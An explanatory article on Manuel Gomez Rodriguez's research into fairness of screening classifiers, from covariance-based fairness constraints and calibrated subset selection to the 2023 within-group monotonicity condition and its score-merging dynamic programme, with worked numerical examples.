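# Manuel Gomez Rodriguez on Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers

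## Fairness between groups and calibrated screening, 2017 to 2022

Employers, universities and hospitals often have far more candidates for jobs, places or medical trials than they can examine closely. Many use a screening classifier, a model that scores each candidate's likelihood of being qualified from 0 to 1, and examine only a shortlist drawn from the top scores. Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Kaiserslautern, Germany, has worked for about a decade on making such decisions fair. His early papers dealt with between-group fairness, meaning any requirement that compares groups, such as equal selection rates for women and men. In 2023 he turned to fairness within a single group. In *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argued that scores that are correct on average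 can still favour a group's weaker candidates over its stronger ones.

### Scores, cutoffs and calibration

In this literature, "qualified" is a yes-or-no label, such as whether a patient meets a trial's criteria or a borrower repays a loan. In practice, someone has to choose a measurable proxy for the label, and a poor choice can carry old biases into the scores.

The usual way to turn scores into a shortlist is a threshold rule. It shortlists everyone scoring above a cutoff, rejects everyone below it, and chooses at random among those exactly at the cutoff.

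A classifier is calibrated if, among all applicants with score *a*, a fraction *a* is qualified. If a calibrated classifier scores 10 of 100 applicants at 0.8, 20 at 0.5 and 70 at 0.1, the expected number of qualified applicants is 8 among the first 10, 10 among the next 20 and 7 among the last 70, or 25 in total.

Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. If 25 of 100 applicants were qualified, a model that gave all of them the score 0.25 would be calibrated, but nobody could use it to choose between them. Calibration also holds only on average over the whole population. Eight of the ten people who score 0.8 are qualified, but calibration does not determine how many of those eight are women and how many are men.

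### Constraints that compare groups

*Fairness Constraints*, by Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Gomez Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi, is the central paper of the early programme. They first posted it in 2015 and presented it at the AISTATS conference in 2017. The paper starts from two notions in anti-discrimination law. Disparate treatment means that a decision depends on a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Disparate impact means that the outcomes fall disproportionately on one group, whatever the intent. A designer can avoid disparate treatment by deleting the attribute from the data, but disparate impact may remain because other features usually correlate with the attribute.

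They measured disparate impact with the "80%-rule", which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. Under this rule, the selection rate of the group selected less often should be at least 80% of the other group's. The *p*%-rule generalises this by replacing 80 with *p*. It is awkward to train against because the ratio of selection rates is a non-convex function of the classifier's parameters, so an optimiser can get stuck. The ratio also doesn't change when the parameters change unless someone crosses the decision boundary, the surface in feature space that separates acceptances from rejections.

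Zafar and his co-authors therefore replaced the ratio with a covariance. Let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ belongs to the group in question and 0 otherwise, let $\bar z$ be the average of the $z_i$, and let $d_\theta(x_i)$ be the signed distance of the person's features from the boundary, positive on the accepting side. Training then minimises the ordinary loss $L(\theta)$ subject to

$$-c \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i)\;\le\; c .$$

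The constraint has no effect when the bound $c$ is large, but as $c$ shrinks towards zero, group membership and distance from the boundary must become uncorrelated. With two groups, the expression in the middle equals $\bar z(1-\bar z)$ times the difference between the groups' mean distances, so the constraint limits how far apart those means can be.

For logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard types of classifier, the constrained problem stays convex, so training still finds the best solution. The classifier uses group membership during training but not when it decides about a new person, so it also avoids disparate treatment. The method can handle several sensitive attributes at once, and attributes with more than two values. The team tested it on the Adult dataset (45,222 people, with an income above $50,000 as the label) and on a bank's marketing records (41,188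 clients). Tightening the bound steadily raised the *p*%-rule value, often with a small loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, the constrained classifiers reached parity by moving men into the negative class and women into the positive class. On the bank data, they only took positive decisions away from the favoured group, because that reduced accuracy less.

They also reversed the problem, minimising the covariance while allowing the loss to grow by at most a factor of $1+\gamma$. They did this to match the "business necessity" defence, under which an employer may justify some disparate impact. One version sets a separate limit for each person in the training data, and can prevent people whom the unconstrained classifier accepted from being rejected.

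The method's weak point is its proxy, because two groups can have equal mean distances from the boundary but unequal shares above it. The authors acknowledge that they observed the link between covariance and the *p*%-rule only empirically.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, preferred equal error rates to equal selection rates where reliable records show who was qualified. They controlled error rates with a similar covariance, computed from misclassified people. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, replaced strict equality with the requirement that each group do at least as well as it would under another group's classifier, or under enforced parity. They conceded that what a group prefers as a whole may not suit some of its members. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez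 and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, observed that a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so a bank that applies fixed cutoffs to imperfect predictions can keep repeating the same mistakes. They proposed learning partly random decision rules instead.

### Equal shares, wrong people

All the group criteria above concern rates or averages. A firm that interviews 20% of its female applicants and 20% of its male applicants has equal selection rates no matter which women it picks.

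This objection is older than the programme. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave several examples of decisions that satisfy statistical parity, their term for equal selection rates, but are still plainly unfair to individuals. In one, the most talented students of a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that knows only the majority's habits recruits from finance, so it meets its parity target but selects the minority's less talented students. In another, a decision maker deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to give the group a bad track record. Dwork and her co-authors had heard of a milder version in practice, in which certain firms that are audited on how many minority candidates they interview take less care to invite the best ones. They proposed treating similar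 individuals similarly. This requires an agreed measure of how similar two people are for the task, and they counted access to such a measure among the most challenging parts of their framework.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed the same failure in the covariance method, using the code that Zafar's team had released. They first simulated a labour market of 2,000 people in which past hiring depended only on work experience. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men 11, and women had longer hair. The constrained classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates by using hair length, since it could not use sex directly. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

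The second test used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers added a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The constraint moved 43 people from admission to rejection, including 5 women, each with features more typical of the male applicants. That number is small, the bias was artificial, and most of the changed decisions concerned people close to the boundary. But the mechanism is general, because a classifier that must raise a group's selection rate without access to group membership will favour candidates with features typical of the group, which can change how candidates within the group are ranked.

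Lipton and colleagues recommended a separate cutoff for each group, applied to the probability that a person is qualified given their features and group. This preserves the order within each group, and they proved that it gives the best accuracy for a given level of parity. On the admissions data, it came close to full parity with less than a 1% drop in accuracy relative to the covariance method, which could not exceed a 77.6%-rule. But the decision maker must use group membership when deciding, which Zafar's team had set out to avoid.

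### Calibrated subset selection

By 2022 Gomez Rodriguez was working with Lequn Wang and Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University on a different question, which was what a screening classifier can guarantee about the quality of a shortlist. In *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022), they looked for the shortest shortlist from a pool of *m* candidates that contains at least *k* qualified ones in expectation.

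Someone who knew each candidate's true probability of being qualified, given the features, could solve this problem separately for every pool. But those probabilities generally can't be learned from data without assumptions about how the candidates are distributed. The method therefore relies on calibration, which doesn't provide a guarantee for each individual pool. Suppose that *m* = 100 and *k* = 5, and that there are two types of candidate, one always qualified and the other qualified 5% of the time. A pool of the first type needs a shortlist of 5, while a pool of the second type needs all 100. If a calibrated classifier gives both types the same score, the expected shortlist length is the same for both pools, so it is wrong by at least 47.5 places for at least one of them. A guarantee on average across pools is still possible.

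For that average, Theorem 4.1 settles the matter. Let *h* be a calibrated classifier with finitely many scores $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_B$, and let $\rho_b$ be the share of the population that receives score $\mu_b$. Among all policies that use only the scores of *h* and deliver *k* qualified candidates in expectation, a threshold rule gives the smallest expected shortlist, provided that the target is attainable at all. Its cutoff is

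$$t_h=\sup\Big\{\mu\in\{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_B\}\;:\;\sum_{b:\,\mu_b\ge\mu}\mu_b\,\rho_b\;\ge\;\frac{k}{m}\Big\},$$

and candidates who score exactly $t_h$ enter the shortlist by lottery, each with probability

$$\theta_h=\frac{k/m-\sum_{b:\,\mu_b>t_h}\mu_b\,\rho_b}{\sum_{b:\,\mu_b=t_h}\mu_b\,\rho_b}.$$

The threshold is the highest score at which the expected number of qualified people with that score or above reaches the target. The lottery then admits just enough people at that score to hit the target exactly.

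If the earlier pool of 100 is typical of the population and *k* = 12, the ten people at 0.8 are too few, because only 8 of them are expected to be qualified. Adding the twenty at 0.5 raises the expected number of qualified candidates to 18, so the cutoff is 0.5. The lottery must supply 4 of the 10 qualified people expected at that score, so $\theta_h = 0.4$. The expected shortlist is 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18 people.

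No other policy does better because each place counts equally toward the shortlist's length, and if the scores are calibrated, a place given to someone with score $\mu_b$ yields $\mu_b$ qualified candidates in expectation. Places should therefore go to the highest scores first, and any policy with a shorter expected list yields fewer than *k* qualified candidates in expectation.

Some calibrated classifiers give shorter lists than others, and Gomez Rodriguez and his co-authors defined dominance to compare them. A calibrated classifier *h* dominates another, *h′*, if any two candidates who share a score under *h* also share one under *h′*, which means that *h* makes every distinction *h′* makes. A corollary of the theorem states that the expected shortlist under *h* is then never longer than under *h′*, because any policy based on the coarser scores of *h′* can also be applied using the finer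 scores of *h*.

In the example, merging the top two scores gives 30 people a common score of 0.6 and raises the number of places needed to reach 12 qualified candidates from 18 to 20. Giving everyone a score of 0.25 raises it to 48. The result applies only when one classifier is formed by merging the other's scores. If two classifiers divide the population along different lines, the one with more distinct scores does not necessarily need fewer places.

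Real classifiers are only roughly calibrated, so the paper also contains an algorithm, Calibrated Subset Selection, that works with any classifier and *n* past candidates who are known to be qualified or unqualified. For each possible cutoff, it estimates the fraction of all candidates who are both qualified and above the cutoff. It then picks the highest cutoff at which this estimate is at least $k/m+\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$. The square root is a safety margin for sampling error. With this margin, the probability that the shortlists contain at least *k* qualified candidates in expectation is at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the distribution of candidates. With *m* = 100, *k* = 5, *n* = 10,000 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, values used in the paper's experiments, the margin is about 0.012, so the estimated number of qualified people on a shortlist must be at least 6.2 or so, rather than 5. The proof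 that the shortlists are also close to the shortest possible relies on the assumption that a higher score never means a lower chance of being qualified, again across the population as a whole.

A single cutoff can treat groups very differently if the classifier is less accurate for one of them. In simulated screening on US census data, with employment as the label, Wang and colleagues added noise to the scores of the minority group only, and the standard algorithm shortlisted fewer and fewer of its members. They proposed a variant that runs the procedure separately for each group, with its own target number, calibration data and cutoff. The variant was partly inspired by the Rooney rule, under which an employer must interview at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. In the same simulation, it kept supplying enough qualified candidates from both groups. Where data about a group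 are scarce or the scores poor, its part of the shortlist grows longer, so the decision maker has more candidates to review and a reason to collect better data.

The 2022 guarantees concern how many qualified people reach the shortlist, from the whole pool or from each group. By that standard, a calibrated classifier with a cutoff was optimal, finer scores could only shorten the list, and separate cutoffs ensured representation for each group. Okati and colleagues later wrote that the findings "lend support to focusing on calibration as the only requirement". But even the version with separate cutoffs takes each group's candidates in the order of the original scores, and neither calibration over the whole population nor a guaranteed number of qualified people ensures that this order is right within the group.

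## The 2023 argument: calibrated scores can favour a group's weaker candidates

Okati and colleagues presented their argument in July 2023 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. It depends on the group qualification rate, the fraction of a group's members with a given score who are qualified. Calibration determines only the weighted average of these rates across groups at each score, so one group's rate can fall as the score rises, even while the rate for the whole population goes up.

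### Proposition 2.1

Let $f(X)$ be a candidate's score and $Z$ the candidate's group. Let $Y$ be 1 for a qualified candidate and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be 1 for a shortlisted candidate and 0 for a rejected one. Suppose that a threshold rule has its cutoff between a lower score $a$ and a higher score $b$, and that some group $z$ has a higher qualification rate at $a$ than at $b$. Proposition 2.1 states that

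$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y(1-S)\mid f(X)=a, Z=z\right] \;>\; \mathbb{E}\left[YS\mid f(X)=b, Z=z\right].$$

The left side is the share of the group's members at $a$ who are qualified and rejected. The right side is the share of its members at $b$ who are qualified and shortlisted.

The proof takes one line. The rule rejects everyone at $a$, so the left side is the group's qualification rate at $a$. It shortlists everyone at $b$, so the right side is the group's qualification rate at $b$, which is lower by assumption. The proof does not use calibration, and the assumption can hold even when the scores are calibrated.

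Suppose that 200 people apply, and a classifier gives half of them a score of 0.4 and the other half 0.6.

| Score | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 28 of 80 qualified (35%) | 12 of 20 qualified (60%) | 40 of 100 qualified |
| 0.6 | 52 of 80 qualified (65%) | 8 of 20 qualified (40%) | 60 of 100 qualified |

Both scores are calibrated. A cutoff of 0.5 works sensibly for the majority, but among minority candidates it rejects those with a 60% chance of being qualified and shortlists those with a 40% chance.

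The rule shortlists half of each group, so comparing selection rates would reveal no problem. Comparing error rates would show that the rule shortlists 52 of the 80 qualified majority candidates but only 8 of the 20 qualified minority candidates. That gap alone would not show that the minority candidates are ranked in the wrong order.

The employer also loses, because replacing the 20 shortlisted minority candidates with the 20 rejected ones would raise the number of qualified people on the list from 60 to 64. This is consistent with the 2022 theorem on threshold rules, since that theorem compares only policies based solely on the score.

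### Simpson's paradox and small groups

In the example, the order is wrong in one group. When it is wrong in every group, at every cutoff, the result is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses within each group. Suppose that, among people who score 0.4, 16 of the 20 members of group A and 24 of the 80 members of group B are qualified. Among those who score 0.6, 56 of the 80 members of A and 4 of the 20 members of B are qualified. The scores are again calibrated, since 40 of the 100 people who score 0.4 are qualified, as are 60 of the 100 who score 0.6. But from the lower score to the higher, the share who are qualified falls from 80% to 70% in group A and from 30% to 20% in group B. The overall share rises only because most of the people with the higher score belong to A, the group with the higher rates.

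Okati and colleagues argue that people have observed such reversals in several fields where group membership influences both a person's features and the outcome. They cite a 1982 article on Simpson's paradox in real life and a book by Judea Pearl on causal reasoning. Neither concerns screening classifiers, so they needed their own experiments to show how often the problem arises in screening.

This can be expected mostly in small groups, because calibration limits a larger group's rate more tightly. Suppose again that the majority makes up 80 of the 100 people at each score. At 0.4, 40 people are qualified, so the majority's rate is at most 50%, even if none of the 20 minority candidates is qualified. At 0.6, 60 people are qualified, so the majority's rate is at least 50%, even if all 20 minority candidates are qualified. The majority's rate therefore cannot fall from the lower score to the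 higher, while the minority's could drop from 100% to 0. If the scores were closer together, the majority's rate could fall too, but by less than the minority's.

Gomez Rodriguez and his co-authors worry that this may perpetuate historical bias. Interviewers can choose only from the shortlist, so a group's best candidates may never get a chance. The shortlist can also mislead the interviewers. In the 200-candidate example, exactly half of each group is qualified, yet interviewers would find 65% of the shortlisted majority candidates qualified and only 40% of the minority ones. Dwork and colleagues had described someone producing this kind of bad track record on purpose, but here it can happen without ill will.

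For the point about lost candidates, the 2023 paper cites *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019), a study of selection under quotas. In its example, 12 people apply for four committee seats, and the committee must have two men, two women and at least one member of each of three races. The highest-scoring committee that meets the quotas totals 373 points. It includes the two best men but neither of the two best women, and passes over the top Black and Asian candidates. Another committee includes the best man, the best woman and a top Black candidate, and totals only one point less. Yang and colleagues observed that without quotas, picking the highest scores would always take the best members of each group. This is true only if the scores rank each group's members correctly, an assumption the 2023 paper questions.

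### Within-group monotonicity

The condition that the authors propose is within-group monotonicity. A classifier $f$ satisfies it if, for every group $z$ and every pair of scores $a<b$ that members of the group receive,

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid f(X)=a, Z=z)\;\le\;\Pr(Y=1\mid f(X)=b, Z=z).$$

The condition is that within every group, the qualification rate must never fall as the score rises. No threshold rule can then produce the unfairness in Proposition 2.1. If the rate in some group is lower at the higher of two scores, any cutoff between them produces that unfairness.

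The classifier does not need group membership as an input, and the features need not reveal it, but checking the condition requires group data. The condition also concerns averages over people who share a group and a score. Two women who both score 0.6 may have very different chances of being qualified, so a within-group monotone classifier can still lead to rejecting some women who are more likely to be qualified than some of the women shortlisted.

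Within-group monotonicity does not restrict how groups compare with one another. Suppose the 200 candidates have the same scores as before, but the qualified people are distributed differently.

| Score | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36 of 80 qualified (45%) | 4 of 20 qualified (20%) | 40 of 100 qualified |
| 0.6 | 54 of 80 qualified (67.5%) | 6 of 20 qualified (30%) | 60 of 100 qualified |

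Both groups' rates rise with the score, so this classifier is within-group monotone. But a majority candidate who scores 0.6 has a 67.5% chance of being qualified, while a minority candidate with the same score has a 30% chance. A cutoff at 0.5 also rejects majority candidates who are more likely to be qualified than the minority candidates it shortlists. Within-group monotonicity doesn't require equal selection rates either. If every minority candidate scored 0.4, the rule would shortlist none of them, and the classifier would still be monotone within that group.

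### Is within-group calibration too much to ask?

Within-group calibration, an older and stronger condition, would remove these differences. It requires that, among the members of each group with score $a$, a fraction $a$ be qualified, so that a score means the same in every group. A higher score then always means a higher rate of qualified members, so within-group calibration implies within-group monotonicity. The second table shows that the reverse does not hold.

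Okati and colleagues argue that this is more than screening needs and often cannot be achieved. Their method for repairing a classifier merges adjacent scores, giving everyone who had one of them the same new score. By Proposition 5.4, no such merging can produce within-group calibration when two groups have equal shares of the candidates at every score but one has a lower qualification rate at every score.

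This happens because merging scores averages each group's rates. The two groups are spread over the merged scores in the same proportions, so both averages use the same weights, and the group that was lower at every score stays lower. The common score lies strictly between the two averages, so it is wrong for both groups. The same is true whenever each group's share of candidates stays constant from score to score, as in the second table. Merging the two scores there gives everyone 0.5, although about 56% of the majority and 25% of the minority are qualified. That classifier was already within-group monotone and needed no change.

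Where merging does achieve within-group calibration, it can remove every distinction the classifier made. Suppose that each of two groups has 50 members who score 0.4 and 50 who score 0.6. In the first group, 16 of those at 0.4 and 34 of those at 0.6 are qualified. In the second, the numbers are 24 and 26. The higher score has more qualified members in both groups, so within-group monotonicity holds with both scores kept. Within-group calibration holds only after the two scores are merged, which gives everyone 0.5, the share of each group that is qualified. According to the paper, within-group calibration can reduce any number of scores to one in this way, even when within-group monotonicity would keep them all.

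These results are about merging, however, and there are other ways to calibrate. A classifier that used group membership could give the minority candidates in the second table scores of 0.2 and 0.3, and the majority candidates 0.45 and 0.675, which would achieve within-group calibration without losing any detail. But the authors point out that a classifier may not have access to group membership, for privacy, legal or regulatory reasons.

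The authors acknowledge a drawback to giving up within-group calibration. In their census data, people with the same score but from different groups often had significantly different chances of being qualified, even after the repair. The authors warn that "one should be cautious about comparing candidates from different groups", and advise a separate cutoff for each group, as Wang and colleagues had proposed for applying the Rooney rule.

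This advice is slightly at odds with the rest of the argument. A decision maker who applies separate cutoffs has to know each candidate's group. If they also know the group qualification rates, they could rank each group's members by those rates. In the first table, they would then take minority candidates scored 0.4 before those scored 0.6. Within-group monotonicity is therefore most useful where everyone must be ranked together, or where the rules permit separate cutoffs but not separate scores. With a common ranking and a common cutoff, the problem of comparing groups remains.

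### Earlier notions of fairness inside groups

The precedent with the closest name is "in-group monotonicity", which FA*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) requires of ranked lists such as those recruiters use. Among protected candidates, and separately among all others, nobody may rank above someone with a higher quality score. The algorithm sorts each group by quality and adds the best remaining protected candidate whenever the list would otherwise contain too few protected candidates. The condition applies to the top of one particular list and takes the quality scores as given. In the 200-candidate example, a list that ranks the minority candidates scored 0.6 above those scored 0.4 would satisfy it.

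In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018), Speicher, Heidari and colleagues measured unfairness by how unequally people benefit from a classifier's decisions. They assigned each person a benefit of 2 for an undeserved acceptance, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an undeserved rejection, and measured the inequality with indices that economists use for incomes. The total splits into a part between groups and a part within them, and they showed that reducing only the first can increase the second, and even the total. Within-group monotonicity concerns only the order of a group's members, but under this measure a classifier that orders every group correctly still causes unfairness within a group whenever it makes both correct and incorrect decisions about its members.

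Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, came closer to the 2023 concern. They called a rule fair within groups if everyone it selects from a group is more likely to be qualified than everyone it rejects from that group. They then worked out how a decision maker would maximise profit if the same share of the people selected from each group had to be qualified. As long as selecting people is profitable at that share, the best policy is to select as many as possible. If the required share is lower than the share qualified in the whole group, this means starting with the group's least promising members and leaving out the most promising. In one simulated loan market, the optimal policy gave loans to members of a small group with repayment probabilities of up to 0.84 and refused everyone above that. The small group had the higher average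 repayment rate, so the people harmed by such a rule need not belong to a disadvantaged group. If the share qualified must also be equal among the people rejected from each group, the optimal rule is unfair within every group but one. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), questioned whether constraints that leave some subgroups significantly worse off are appropriate.

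Lipton and colleagues had shown that a fairness constraint between groups can reverse the order of two members of the same group. In January 2023, a few months before the ICML paper, Kim, Yu and Kim proposed a way to limit such reversals in *Within-Group Fairness* (2023). Under their strict condition, the constraint may turn rejections into acceptances or acceptances into rejections within each group, but not both. On real datasets, they found they could reduce these reversals without losing accuracy or fairness between groups.

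Kim and colleagues treat the unconstrained model's order as correct. They assume that historical bias in the training data lies between groups and not among the members of one group, and they say this assumption needs more debate. The 200-candidate example gives a separate reason to doubt that an unconstrained model's order is correct, because its scores put the minority candidates in the wrong order without any fairness constraint.

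## The 2023 repair: merging neighbouring scores

Okati and colleagues make a classifier within-group monotone by changing its scores but not the underlying model. If two scores put members of some group in the wrong order, the method can give everyone with either score one shared score, so that no cutoff can separate them. Each merger removes a distinction between candidates, so the aim is to keep as many distinctions as possible.

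### From bins to cells

The method starts from a calibrated classifier with finitely many scores, $a_1<\dots<a_n$. Anyone whose model has a continuous output must first group its values into such a list, because no amount of data can guarantee that continuous scores are calibrated. All candidates with the same score form a bin, and a set of merged bins forms a cell. If bin $j$ holds a share $\rho_j$ of the population and cell $\mathcal{A}$ holds a share $\rho_{\mathcal{A}}$, everyone in the cell receives the score

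$$a_{\mathcal{A}}=\frac{1}{\rho_{\mathcal{A}}}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{A}}\rho_j\,a_j .$$

This weighted average keeps the classifier calibrated. If 20 people score 0.3 and 10 score 0.6, the expected number of qualified people is 6 + 6 = 12 out of 30, which matches the weighted average of 0.4. A group's qualification rate in a cell is also an average of its rates in the bins, but weighted by the number of the group's members in each bin.

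The method looks for a way to group the bins into as many cells as possible while making the classifier within-group monotone. At least one suitable grouping always exists, because merging all the bins gives everyone the same score, so no one can be ranked in the wrong order.

In a workshop version of the paper, Okati and colleagues merge 15 scores into 9 using census data, with groups defined by citizenship status. The top three scores, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.86, become 0.82. The next three become 0.72, two lower pairs merge, and the other five scores stay the same. Each original score covers roughly the same number of people, so the new top score covers about a fifth of the population. To find 5 qualified people in a pool of 100, an employer would need about 6.1 places instead of 5.8, and would fill them by drawing lots among about 20 people instead of about 7.

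### Why the authors do not retrain the model

Altering finished scores works with any classifier, including one that an employer has bought and cannot inspect, and it requires no extra training. Okati and colleagues also point out that building fairness into training commonly requires the group attribute, which the classifier may not be allowed to use. But the repair itself requires a sample of people whose groups are known, to estimate each group's rate at each score, and the covariance method that Gomez Rodriguez developed with Zafar needed group membership only during training.

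Research on between-group fairness offers some evidence that adjusting a finished model sacrifices little accuracy. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets and compared ways of equalising error rates across groups. Setting a separate cutoff for each group on the most accurate model matched or beat every tested method that changed the training or the data. However, they used only tabular data and did not test the order of candidates within groups.

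Those separate cutoffs also require the decision maker to know each candidate's group. So does the method in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026), which applies to classifiers with finitely many scores. It starts from scores that are calibrated within each group and finds the best decisions for which selected candidates are equally likely to be qualified in every group, and the same holds among rejected candidates. The 2023 repair, however, needs group data only once, to decide which bins to merge. It produces a table that converts old scores to new ones in the same way for everybody.

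Retraining could in principle still do better than merging, because merging uses only the existing scores. If a model gives the same score to two candidates with very different chances of being qualified, merging cannot separate them. Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that the best possible trade-offs between a decision maker's goals and group fairness are the same whether the designer intervenes before, during or after training, but their optimal rules use each person's probability of being qualified given all the features, not just the existing score.

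### Why only neighbouring scores merge

If any two bins could merge, finding the grouping with the most cells would be NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in time polynomial in the number of bins. Fifteen bins allow about 1.4 billion groupings.

The proof starts from the puzzle of whether a set of positive integers can be split into two non-empty subsets with the same average. The set {1, 2, 3, 6} can be split this way, into {3} and {1, 2, 6}, but {1, 2, 4} cannot. American Scientist's *The Easiest Hard Problem* describes the better-known version, in which the goal is to make the sums of the two subsets as close as possible.

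To turn the puzzle into a screening problem, Okati and colleagues scale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and create one bin of equal size for each number $s$. Group 1's qualification rate in that bin is $s$ and group 2's is $1-s$, and group 1 makes up the same majority share of every bin. In any cell, group 1's rate is the average of the cell's numbers, and group 2's rate is 1 minus that average. If two cells have different averages, one group's rate rises from the lower-scored cell to the higher while the other's falls, so two cells are acceptable only if their averages are equal. Further merging can reduce any acceptable grouping with more than two cells to two, so an algorithm that found the largest grouping would also solve the puzzle.

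The authors found no earlier proof that the puzzle is hard, so they supplied one. They started from the problem of splitting $n$ numbers with sum $\sigma$ into two groups equal in count and sum, which is known to be NP-complete. They added two copies of the number $n\sigma$. Any split with equal averages must put these two large numbers in different groups, and the remaining numbers must then split equally in count and sum.

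The two cells in the proof have the same overall score, so the classifier would not distinguish between them. The proof therefore shows that maximising the number of cells is hard, but leaves open whether maximising the number of distinct scores is also hard. The authors do not mention this limitation.

A more practical reason to restrict the mergers is that merging non-neighbouring scores can reverse the order of candidates. Suppose that three bins of equal size have scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Merging the first and third gives their members 0.35, so the people who used to rank highest fall behind those at 0.5. By Proposition 3.3, a repair avoids such reversals if each cell is an unbroken run of neighbouring scores. Candidates may become tied, but nobody overtakes anyone else. The restriction also leaves far fewer groupings. The only choice is whether to cut at each of the $n-1$ gaps between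 neighbours, which gives $2^{n-1}$ groupings, or 16,384 for 15 bins.

However, the repair can only replace a wrong order with a tie, not correct it. In the earlier 200-candidate example, where the minority's order was wrong, it has to give all 200 people a score of 0.5. The majority candidates, whom the classifier had ranked correctly, also lose their order. A shortlist expected to contain 60 qualified people then needs 120 places instead of 100.

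### Where the standard algorithm fails

When only neighbouring bins can merge, the problem resembles isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing sequence to data. A standard algorithm, Pool Adjacent Violators, merges neighbours that are in the wrong order until all are in order. Okati and colleagues adapted it to merge two neighbouring bins whenever any group's rate falls from one to the next. The result is always within-group monotone, but the algorithm may merge more bins than necessary, leaving fewer scores.

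They show this with three bins and two groups, where each group has the same number of people in every bin. In a pool of 90, that makes 15 people per group and bin. With one choice of the example's free parameter ($\alpha=0.2$), the numbers are:

| Bin | Score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 6 of 15 qualified (40%) | 3 of 15 qualified (20%) |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3 of 15 qualified (20%) | 9 of 15 qualified (60%) |
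| 3 | 0.5 | 12 of 15 qualified (80%) | 3 of 15 qualified (20%) |

Group 1's rate drops from bin 1 to bin 2, and group 2's drops from bin 2 to bin 3. Pool Adjacent Violators starts from the bottom and merges bins 1 and 2, which gives rates of 30% for group 1 and 40% for group 2. Group 2's rate still drops, from 40% in the merged bin to 20% in bin 3, so the algorithm merges all the bins and gives all 90 people a score of 0.4.

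Leaving bin 1 alone and merging bins 2 and 3 would have been better. The merged cell has rates of 50% and 40%, higher than the 40% and 20% in bin 1. This repair keeps two scores, 0.3 and 0.45. It dominates the complete merger in the sense defined in 2022, so its expected shortlists are never longer.

The algorithm would have found this answer if it had started from the top, but starting there doesn't always work. If group 1's rates were 20%, 80% and 60%, and group 2's were 80%, 40% and 80%, starting from the top would merge all three scores, while starting from the bottom would keep two. The starting point makes no difference with only one group, but with several, merging scores to fix one group's order can upset another's.

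### The dynamic programme

The paper's own algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing the answers. The algorithm fills a table with one entry for each pair of bins $l\le r$. Each entry holds the best acceptable grouping of bins 1 to $r$ whose last cell runs from $l$ to $r$, if one exists.

Lemma 4.3 gives the test for filling in an entry. A last cell $\{l,\dots,r\}$ can follow an acceptable grouping that ends in the cell $\{k,\dots,l-1\}$ if and only if, for every group $z$,

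$$a_{\{k,\dots,l-1\},z}\;\le\;a_{\{l,\dots,r\},z},$$

where $a_{\mathcal{A},z}$ is group $z$'s qualification rate in cell $\mathcal{A}$. There is no need to compare the new cell with earlier ones, because their rates are already in order. For the same reason, each entry needs to store only the grouping with the most cells.

In the three-bin example, the table looks like this:

| Last cell | Best acceptable grouping up to that cell |
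|---|---|
| {1} | {1} |
| {1,2} | {1,2} |
| {2} | none, because group 1 falls from 40% to 20% |
| {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} |
| {2,3} | {1}, {2,3} |
| {3} | none, because group 2 falls to 20% from 60% or 40% |

Three of these entries end at bin 3 and so cover the whole population. The one with the most cells is {1}, {2,3}.

The lemma requires a check that the earlier grouping exists, but the paper's pseudocode omits it. Without the check, the programme could build on an empty entry and return a grouping with some bins missing. Adding the check is easy and does not affect the theorem.

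The running time grows with $n^3$ times the number of groups, because there are about $n^2/2$ entries, each with up to $n$ possible predecessors to compare in every group. For 40 scores and four groups, that is at most 256,000 comparisons, while there are about 550 billion ways to merge neighbouring bins.

A decision maker who can accept small violations may set a tolerance $\tau_z$ for each group, which allows the group's rate to fall by up to that amount. The programme compares only neighbouring cells, so small falls can add up to more than the tolerance, although Okati and colleagues state that the limit will hold between any two of the new scores. With a tolerance of 0.05, a group with rates of 50%, 46% and 42% would pass, even though the total fall is 8 percentage points. To enforce the limit between every pair of scores, the programme would have to track each group's highest rate so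 far.

The programme also counts every cell equally, whichever scores it merges. With a tolerance of 0.25 for both groups in the three-bin example, the partition {1,2}, {3} becomes acceptable alongside {1}, {2,3}. Both have two cells, but only {1,2}, {3} keeps the top score separate, which matters when the shortlist is small. The authors list optimising something other than the number of cells as future work.

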